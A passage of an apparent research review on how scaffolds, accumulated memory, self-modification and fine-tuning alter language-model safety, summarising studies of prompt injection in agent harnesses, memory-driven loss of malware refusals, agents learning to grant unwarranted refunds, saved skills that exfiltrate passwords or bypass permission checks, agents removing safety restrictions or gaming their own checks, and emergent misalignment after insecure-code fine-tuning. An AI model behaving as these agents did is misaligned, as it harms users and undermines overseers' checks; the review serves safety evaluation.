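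Rewording requests also affects how safely models answer, but not in a consistent direction. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms, produced partly by machine translation and by mixing languages. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically clear changes were towards safer answers.

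Some of Gringras's results look like changes in behaviour. XSTest and OR-Bench aren't multiple-choice, so map-reduce can't remove their answer options. Their score rose under map-reduce because models refused fewer harmless prompts. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of them, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful prompts, 83.2%, down from 94.4%. Since three quarters of the prompts are harmless, a model can get a better score while complying with more harmful requests.

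### What the averages hide

The ReAct and critic scaffolds each lowered safety scores by 0.8 points on average, well within the 2-point margin. ReAct may have had such a small effect because it often did very little. It calls the model again only after a tool call, and only about a quarter of recorded runs (3,517 of 14,441) included one. An agent that searches the web and runs code might behave quite differently.

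The critic's average combines a gain on TruthfulQA with a loss on BBQ. The BBQ loss came from questions whose passage contains the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. To investigate, Gringras tested chains of four model calls that differed only in their review instructions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points in every model. When the instructions strongly emphasized bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral), and the models more often answered "unknown" even though the passage settled the question. The wording of the review mattered more than the number of calls. The added "unknown" answers make the models less accurate, but it is debatable whether they make them less safe.

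Models' scores can also move in opposite directions on the same questions. The table gives the share of sycophancy questions on which each model resisted the user's view.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

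Opus dropped from first place to third, and its lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to 2.4. This may be because Opus copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions on about half the items, while Llama 4 did so on only a quarter. Opus resisted the user on 18.7% of the items where it copied them and on 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 resisted on 12.4% of the items where it copied them, close to its direct rate, and on 35.8% of the rest, where the workers saw no sign of the user's views. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the two groups of items may differ in other ways.

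Averaged across these models and benchmarks, the ReAct and critic scaffolds changed the overall score very little. But a developer can't use these averages to predict how one model's score will change. Someone who relied on the direct sycophancy scores would have overestimated Opus's score under map-reduce by 16.8 points and underestimated Llama 4's by 18.8, so applying a standard correction to every model fails here, as it does for ability scores.

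The results for individual models also changed more between versions of the study than the pooled result did. In the February 2026 policy brief, Opus lost 11.2 points and Llama 4 lost 3.3 under map-reduce across all the benchmarks. After the revision, Opus lost 15.5 and Llama 4 gained 0.9, while the pooled loss remained 7.3. Gringras also estimated how reliably a single overall safety score would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.00 in an early summary and 0.25 after revision, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is far too wide to justify basing a release decision on one overall score.

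### Limits, and larger or smaller effects elsewhere

Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, which are convenient proxies for more serious risks. He did not test help with weapons or hacking, or scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Tests for scheming may be just as sensitive to format and scaffold, but this study can't show whether they are.

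Another limitation is that Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test pipeline and was one of the six models tested. The main result doesn't depend on Opus, since the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points without it. But small choices about prompts or answer extraction could still favour Opus. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions.

Scaffolds from actual products and research tools can have much larger effects. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, with and without five scaffolds for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any of the answers was harmful. When the requests were not disguised, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of them without a scaffold, 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. In the other two scaffolds, its rate rose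 by at most 2 points. GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, did no worse in any of the five scaffolds than without one. One request is 2% of the total, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5.2's rise from one failed request to 36 in DrugAgent is too large to be noise.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files, messages and settings that an agent handles while doing a legitimate job. For the four models that they ran in all three scaffolds, these are the shares of runs in which the attack succeeded:

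| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro look equally vulnerable in OpenClaw, but in Hermes the attacks succeed almost three times as often against DeepSeek as against GLM. No single scaffold is safest for every model.

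*ActBench* (2026) found that scaffolds mattered less than models. With the scaffold fixed, changing the model altered the success rate of attacks by 84.3 percentage points. With the model fixed, attacks succeeded in at least 73.7% of runs in every scaffold, so the rates differed by at most 26.3 points. But if a model almost always fails, a scaffold can't raise its failure rate much. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold affected safety more in stronger coding models than in weaker ones. If this holds generally, testing a scaffold only with a weak model can give misleading results about safety as well as ability.

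Two scaffolds with similar scores may also fail on different tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model on 570 tool-use tasks in two scaffolds. The model succeeded on 16 more tasks in one scaffold than in the other, a difference of less than 3 percentage points, but the outcome differed on 134 tasks. An evaluator who compares only the totals would miss most of these differences.

### When an agent writes the scaffold

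People chose all the scaffolds in these experiments, and an agent that rewrites its own may produce quite different ones. The effect sizes therefore don't apply to those scaffolds, but the causes probably do. An agent's edit can easily pass incomplete information to a helper or add an overly strict review step. Gringras recommends tracing what share of the safety instructions reaches the workers, and this check works just as well on a scaffold that no person designed.

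*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its scaffold, and recommends keeping safeguards outside it and reviewing the new code before use. An automated search for scaffolds can also aim to improve safety. Gringras cites AgentBreeder, a search for multi-agent scaffolds in which Rosser and Foerster reported a 79.4% improvement in safety. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety evaluations to the benchmark that each new version of their coding agent must pass. The agent might then learn to satisfy those particular evaluations, as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did with its check for faked tool calls. Developers would therefore need to keep some other safety evaluations out of the search.

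Testing every configuration also requires a lot of computation. Running Gringras's 2,617 questions on all 80 agents from one Darwin Gödel Machine search would take 209,360 answers. Developers could test only the versions they intend to release, but an agent that keeps editing itself in use has no final version. Shorter tests miss small changes. Gringras calculated that 500 questions per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points from a score of 90%. Ten successive edits could each pass such a test while lowering the score by one point, for a total loss of ten points. To catch this, developers have to compare each new version with the one they originally evaluated, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

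## Accumulated memory, tools and workflows: the misevolution experiments

People wrote every scaffold in Gringras's experiment, whereas Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety in agents that change themselves. Such an agent may save memories of past tasks, build tools, rearrange its workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer) or train its own model. They call it *misevolution* when this leads to harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Their experiments cover every part of $S$: the memory, the scaffold (through tools and workflow) and the weights. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may respond differently.

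### Fewer refusals after ordinary coding work

SE-Agent is a coding agent that reviews its own attempts at a problem and saves general strategies from them for later use. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight coding model, for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They then tested whether the same model, given the saved strategies, would still refuse to write malware.

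The test was RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code. Without memory, the model received one line describing it as a helpful coding assistant, followed by the request. With memory, the scaffold also inserted the distilled strategies, records of past experience, an invitation to learn from earlier successful tasks, and reminders that this material could help with the current task. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers.

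| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

In whole numbers, refusals fell from 159 to 87 and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 answers were probably failed or partial attempts, since the grading scale has intermediate scores for irrelevant, incomplete or poor code.

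The weights were the same throughout, so the added text must have made the difference. Whether a model refuses a request depends on everything in its context. After pages about finishing software tasks, the model may treat a request for malware as another software task. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without examining it critically, so they added a caution that the memories were only for reference and that the agent had to decide independently. The caution recovered 12.5 of the 45 lost percentage points.

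It is less clear which part of the text caused the drop. Shao and colleagues report no run with the same invitation and an empty memory, or with an equal amount of unrelated text. The strategies, the encouragement to complete the task and the length of the prompt could each explain some of the drop. The cause matters for repairs because rewriting an invitation is much easier than cleaning up a memory.

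### Copying what was rewarded

An agent can also learn bad habits directly from its memory. The AgentNet system stores successful and failed attempts and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. Shao and colleagues used its prompt format to write 40 test cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The agent saw three past successes, three past failures and the success rate of each available action before answering a new request.

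In customer service, an agent would offer refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them, because refunds had earned high satisfaction scores. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a gunshot victim and suggested breathing deeply, because calming people had worked before. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had succeeded in the past, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases. The average was 71.8%, which fell to 51.4% when the prompt included the caution about memories. Without any memory, the rate was zero for all seven models.

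That zero is less informative than it looks, because the judge had to decide whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision, and an agent with no memory can hardly fail that test. The scaffold's customer-service prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and offered the success rates as a guide. The agents were therefore doing roughly what the prompt asked, using information from memory about which action scored best.

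People had written the memories in these cases. To test whether an agent would develop such a habit on its own, Shao and colleagues had a service agent handle 100 rounds of simulated customer requests and tested it on ten fixed queries every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. In the logs, they found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

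The ratings largely determined what the agent learned. Under the rating prompt that Shao and colleagues publish, which seems to belong to a sales version of the experiment, an agent gets high marks only if it lies about a product. Real customers aren't instructed to reward lies, but many would probably give a high rating for a refund they weren't entitled to. Each test used only ten queries, so the exact timing of the change is uncertain. A sudden change is plausible because one new record can alter what the agent sees in every later conversation. After a sudden change, a safety test from ten rounds earlier may no longer describe the agent.

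### Tools that agents build or adopt

In the tool experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting an archive into a folder, and the agent could save its code as a reusable tool. The second might be to extract an archive containing a malicious file path, which could make a tool that doesn't check paths write outside the chosen folder.

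Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half of these failures, the saved tool was vulnerable. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without necessary checks.

Unlike the memory experiments, this one has no measurement from before the change. Shao and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that wrote new code for the second task, and those agents might have been just as vulnerable. The 65.5% therefore doesn't show that saving tools made the agents less safe.

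Reusing a tool can still create a problem that writing new code might avoid. In one case, an agent built a tool to anonymise customer data by removing names and phone numbers. It later used the same tool on medical records and left in the ages and postal codes, which could be used to identify patients. Testing the tool on customer data would not have shown this problem.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tested agents that adopt tools from elsewhere. They hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to package each sample as a tool. No model refused more than 7.28% of the samples. However, the prompt told the models to rely mainly on the project's description and to use the code only for reference. When the prompt told them to check the project's safety first, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's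 from 2.70% to 68.5%. Unless the second prompt simply made the models suspicious of every project, they could already detect much of the malicious code, so the low refusal rates under the first prompt don't show a limit on their ability.

### A workflow that selects against refusals

The program AFlow searches for better workflows by trying variations and keeping the ones that score well. Shao and colleagues started it from a workflow with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran it for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The best workflow used the model to generate three separate solutions, then used another call to combine them or choose among them.

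On RedCode-Gen, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Neither the search nor the workflow contained anything malicious. The final step tended to select the most detailed solution. In one example, it selected code that contacted an attacker's server instead of code that only printed a message.

A simple calculation shows how much such a step could do. Suppose each of the three attempts has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step picks malicious code whenever it is available. The system then refuses only if all three attempts do, which happens with probability

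$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

This is close to the observed 5.6%. But Shao and colleagues used a sampling setting that makes repeated answers to the same request very similar, so the attempts were not independent. Changes in the wording of the prompts may also have contributed. An instruction to consider safety when choosing raised refusals only to 13.1%, and attacks still succeeded in 77.5% of cases.

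Several agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine search also generated multiple solutions and picked the best. The workflow result suggests that this common way to improve coding scores can weaken refusals even though each call to the model is as safe as before. A refusal rate measured on single calls would then overstate how often the whole system refuses.

### Models that train themselves

In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks, solves them and receives rewards after a computer checks the answers by running Python. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models, two general base models and two coding models, before and after this training.

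| Benchmark | Base 7B | Base 14B | Coder 7B | Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe answers | 64.0% → 59.5% | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.5% → 63.5% | 66.5% → 60.8% |
| HEx-PHI, safe answers | 59.0% → 56.3% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 55.3% → 45.0% |
| SALAD-Bench, safe answers | 75.4% → 69.2% | 78.2% → 70.8% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 73.4% → 67.7% |
| RedCode-Gen, refusals | not tested | not tested | 31.3% → 0.6% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

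Safety fell in all 14 comparisons. The drops on SALAD-Bench are much too large to be sampling error, since the test has more than 21,000 questions. The largest drops were on malicious code, the area closest to the training tasks. However, Shao and colleagues also found losses of safety when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The starting models were not especially safe, so these figures can't show how much safety a carefully safety-trained model would lose.

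Self-training also weakened safety in a Llama model that had learned from its own planning tasks, and in SEAgent, a computer-use agent whose training focuses on tasks it recently failed. On 140 tasks from the RiOSWorld benchmark, the rate at which SEAgent completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it went ahead with a request to put a horrific picture into a video meant to frighten people on social media, which it had declined before training. The unsafe completion rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHA tests. These category figures are rough because each category has only about 14 tasks.

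Shao and colleagues repeated Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps, tested two models every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. A recent checkpoint's result may therefore be a fair guide to the next one's, unlike in the customer-service experiment. But small losses add up over a long run, so the result from step 0 would be a poor guide to safety at step 200.

Extra safety training raised the 7B base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to its original 64.0%. None of these experiments compared self-training with an equal amount of training on tasks that people had chosen. The losses may therefore come from further training in general. Fine-tuning by people can also weaken refusals, as the next section describes.

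### Restoring a description but keeping the memories

In principle, an agent's developer can undo a memory change by deleting the memory. Tallam's ratchet experiment, described in the opening section, tested a partial repair that restored the agent's original description of itself but kept the memories the agent had gathered under an edited description.

Tallam measures what remains after such a repair with a *hysteresis ratio*. Hysteresis is an engineering term for a system whose present state depends on its history as well as on its current settings. If $x_0$ is the system before the change, $x_1$ the system after it, and $R_k$ a repair that restores its layers down to depth $k$, the ratio is

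$$H_k=\frac{D\big(x_0,\,R_k(x_1)\big)}{D(x_0,x_1)+\varepsilon}$$

$D$ is the distance between two states, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A ratio of 0 means the repair fully returned the system to its original state, and 1 means the system is as far from that state as it was before the repair. Tallam could not measure the distance between whole systems and used the score for decisive style instead, so the 0.68 in the opening section applies only to that score.

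The other scores give different ratios when put through the same calculation:

| Score, from 1 to 7 | Original | Edited description only | Edited description and memories | Description restored, memories kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive style | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 0.68 |
| Preference for immediate action | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.94 |
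| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.94 |

The answers therefore regained hardly any thoroughness, though they became somewhat less decisive. The 0.68 may overstate the share of the shift that survived, because the decisive-style score reached the top of the scale and the true shift may have been larger than the scale could record.

The memories came from five messages in which a simulated user said, for example, that the team hated long analysis and rewarded people who moved quickly. The test tasks included a possible data breach and a suspicious payment, where caution matters more, though an agent that keeps its answers short for such a team may just be following the user's wishes. After the restoration, the score for how well the answers matched the agent's current description was 3.6, down from 7.0. Someone who inspected only that description would have wrongly expected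 a careful agent.

Tallam calls the evidence preliminary. It supports the claim that memories can preserve a change after someone reverses its original cause, but the experiment is too small to show how large the effect typically is.

### Skills saved from unsafe successes

Many newer agents save whole procedures, called skills, as well as notes. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) studies what happens when an agent completes a harmful task and saves the method. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically during work on a code project. The hook sends local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the same hook again. Without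 the saved skill, the agent handles this later request safely.

For this to happen, the agent must write the unsafe step into a skill, load that skill for a later task, and then follow it. Mao and colleagues measured each stage separately. They built 25 episodes of 21 tasks each, in which groups of three malicious tasks alternated with groups of three related harmless ones. After each group, a learning method updated the skill library. The agent then did three final harmless tasks with the finished library. Every task began in a new container with a new conversation, so only the skills carried over.

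The experiments tested four agents, Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, with several learning methods, for 21 combinations, all running on the MiniMax-M2.7 model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded one in the final tasks, and 15 caused harm there. The same agents without saved skills caused almost no harm on these tasks. When harmless tasks replaced all the malicious ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

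Learning increased success on malicious tasks in 17 of the 21 combinations, but it also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15. A developer who chose a learning method for its usefulness could easily pick one that also spread harmful procedures.

In two of the combinations, most of the increase in harm came from the first three malicious tasks. The rate of harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% starting rate is oddly high given the 1.5% average in the harmless-only comparison, so the exact size of the increase is somewhat uncertain.

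These rates don't estimate how often users will encounter the problem, because Mao and colleagues built the episodes around three patterns that had already led to unsafe skills or harm in a preliminary search. The agents also completed between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks without any saved skills, and a model that refused more of them would have fewer unsafe successes to learn from. The main lesson for safety evaluators is to include harmless requests in the test too, because a saved skill can cause harm even in response to those.

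### Stopping the harm or repairing the cause

Mao and colleagues also tested protections on OpenClaw. Their method, SafeEvolve, uses one model to look for unsafe steps in each new skill and another to delete or narrow them, without adding any text. It also retires skills that later prove harmful. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, is meant to keep more of the useful procedure. SecureClaw, an existing product, checks and hardens the agent's set-up with fixed rules. The table gives shares of the final harmless tasks.

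| Protection | Loaded an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Each row covers 150 runs, so the three protected versions caused harm in seven, six and eight runs, which is practically the same. SecureClaw completed more of the users' tasks than either form of SafeEvolve. Judged by harm and usefulness, it looks like the best choice.

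But agents protected by SecureClaw still loaded an unsafe skill in about a quarter of runs. If someone later switched off the protection or copied the skills to another agent, the harm could return. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between stopping a harmful event and repairing its cause. They point out that one successful attempt is enough to prove that an attack works, but a claim of recovery has to cover every relevant place where the stored material could become active again. In the research they reviewed, they found little evidence about repairing material derived from unsafe material, or about whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning. Mao and colleagues froze the library for the final tasks, so their experiment doesn't show whether the problem returns either.

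Later versions of a system can inherit an unsafe step in several ways. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that saves a way around a permission check as a skill and reuses it in later workflows. If a developer then trains a model on records of those workflows, the model may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the skill won't remove the shortcut from the weights. They cite MemTX, which separates writing something into memory from accepting it as true and records where each item came from and what depends on it. A developer could at least use that record to find the skills and summaries derived from a bad memory.

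### What deleting the memory would undo

Some of the experiments show a changed model, while others show only a changed context. This table assumes that a developer deletes the agent's notes and records of past tasks but leaves everything else in place.

| Result | Where the change is stored | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent refuses less malware | Text in the prompt | Returns to the set-up that refused 99.4% |
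| Agents copy rewarded refunds or reassurance | Text in the prompt | Should disappear, unless the goal in the prompt causes it again |
| Restored description, decisive answers | Text in the prompt | Returns to the original set-up |
| Harmful saved skills | Skill files | Remains until someone deletes or repairs the skills |
| Vulnerable tools | Saved code | Remains, and the agent may write the same code again |
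| Workflow that favours malicious code | Scaffold | Remains |
| Self-trained models | Weights | Remains |

Only the self-training results show that the model itself acquired different tendencies. In the memory experiments, the same weights produced both the safe and the unsafe answers. The model already tended to comply when text like its accumulated memory came before a request, but a test with an empty memory couldn't reveal this. The 99.4% refusal rate was correct for the set-up in which Shao and colleagues measured it, but it didn't apply to an agent that carried its strategies into every task.

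This makes the risks from memory easier to test in advance than those from changes to weights. A developer can fill an agent's memory with plausible records before release, as Shao and colleagues did in their 40 cases, and measure how the answers change. It is hard to choose records that resemble what thousands of users will produce. Such a test should include false memories of having received permission, which Gong and colleagues mention and the benchmark EAL-Bench links to unauthorised actions.

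Deleting memories or skills also removes what the agent has learned, although some of that may be replaceable. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, skill libraries built only from harmless tasks were about as useful as libraries built from a mix that included malicious tasks, with completion rates of 52.9% and 50.1%. Effects outside the agent are harder to reverse. Deleting the skill that installs the leaking Git hook would protect new projects, but every hook already installed would keep sending out passwords until someone found and removed it.

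## Small weight edits with wide effects: fine-tuning experiments

In the misevolution experiments, only self-training changed the model's weights. Developers more often change weights by *fine-tuning*, which is training a finished model further on a small set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. In many experiments, a small edit to the weights has caused a large change in behaviour, so most earlier safety results may no longer hold after fine-tuning. The size of the effect varies a great deal, though, and some of the reported damage comes from faulty measurement.

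### How small an adapter is

A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. With a *rank* of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count of trained numbers as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, which here comes to

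$$16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$$

The full matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, so the adapter is 0.78% of its size. On GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

Training sets only a small number of values in the adapter, but the product $BA$ is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it can change all 16.8 million entries of $W$. The low rank limits the adapter to responding to 16 combinations of the layer's inputs. If one of those combinations matters in many kinds of conversation, the edit can affect all those kinds of conversation.

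Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains that so few numbers can be enough because fine-tuning data contain far less information than the weights can hold. Citing that lab's research, Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* says that a well-configured adapter can match the performance of full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. Two fine-tuned models can therefore differ even if they score the same on the target task, and a safety test of one may not apply to the other.

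### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards, the models behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

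The experiments also included models trained on two control datasets. One had secure code in response to the same requests. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in these tests, which suggests that insecure code alone was not enough and that the apparent deception of the user also mattered.

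*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the strongest effect in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The rate depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered. The 6% is the fairer estimate because nobody picked those questions for their results.

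Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure version described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life. Another AI model scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. This table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored than the secure version in two training runs with different random seeds.

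| Model | Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No emergent misalignment | No emergent misalignment |

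GPT-4o lost 2.38 points. Only two of the 12 open models were affected in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found the effect in four large models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B.

However, smaller models can also develop emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest set-up that reproduces it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's team tried models as small as half a billion parameters and adapters as small as rank 1 on a single matrix. A rank-1 adapter for the matrix in the example above would have 8,192 trained numbers. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time.

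Differences in training data probably explain most of this disagreement. Turner and colleagues released datasets of openly harmful advice, on health for instance, and such advice is much closer to the test questions than insecure code is. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models they tested. They also cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. A size threshold found with one dataset is therefore weak evidence of the threshold for another.

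The training method may also matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares adapters of several ranks with full fine-tuning on the same data and describes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 as "method-conditional".

### When the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout the insecure-code training. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment score was still close to that of the secure version. After that, alignment fell sharply. In five of the seven affected runs, at least one checkpoint had 90% or more of the task skill and no statistically significant misalignment. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

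The claim that early stopping prevents misalignment seems too optimistic in general. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and the researchers used the same benchmark to choose each checkpoint and to judge it safe. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than the secure version, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one. Early stopping also failed for the medical data, where misalignment appeared on average about 39% of the way through training and no model could keep 90% of the task skill without becoming misaligned.

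### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data and tested which ones could change the model's behaviour. A "toxic persona" feature, which normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters, had the strongest effect. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and decreasing it in misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour.

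On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during its original training, including villains. A villain would plausibly hand over insecure code, so training can easily fit the new examples by strengthening that character. But the same character also has opinions about money, power and violence. One GPT-4o model fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed cash quickly. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of misalignment when they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, which suggests that the model had already learned the villain character.

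*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours a different explanation, that narrow training wears away the model's earlier alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein also lean towards this view, partly because models that started out better aligned lost more alignment. That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because a model with a higher starting score has more room to fall.

Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse about as much as the ordinary version. Erosion of safety training therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect, though both erosion and the strengthening of harmful characters may contribute. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after training. Features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak characters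 became stronger, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues traced the influential features to web documents about villains and domination, so ordinary human writing may supply the characters that fine-tuning brings out.

### Models that pass the usual test

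Real training sets rarely consist entirely of bad examples. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code and saw misalignment only when the insecure share was high, with mild effects at 75%. Wrong health advice caused misalignment when it made up only 25% of the data. The researchers also reversed the damage with few examples. Fine-tuning an affected GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and 120 examples of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%.

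*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these repairs are less complete. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them once with the usual questions and once with a system prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but the rate was 25.0% with the code-like format. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 43.3%.

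Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations had a misalignment rate close to zero on the usual questions. In the code-like format, the rate was 0.41%, which is small but about ten times as high.

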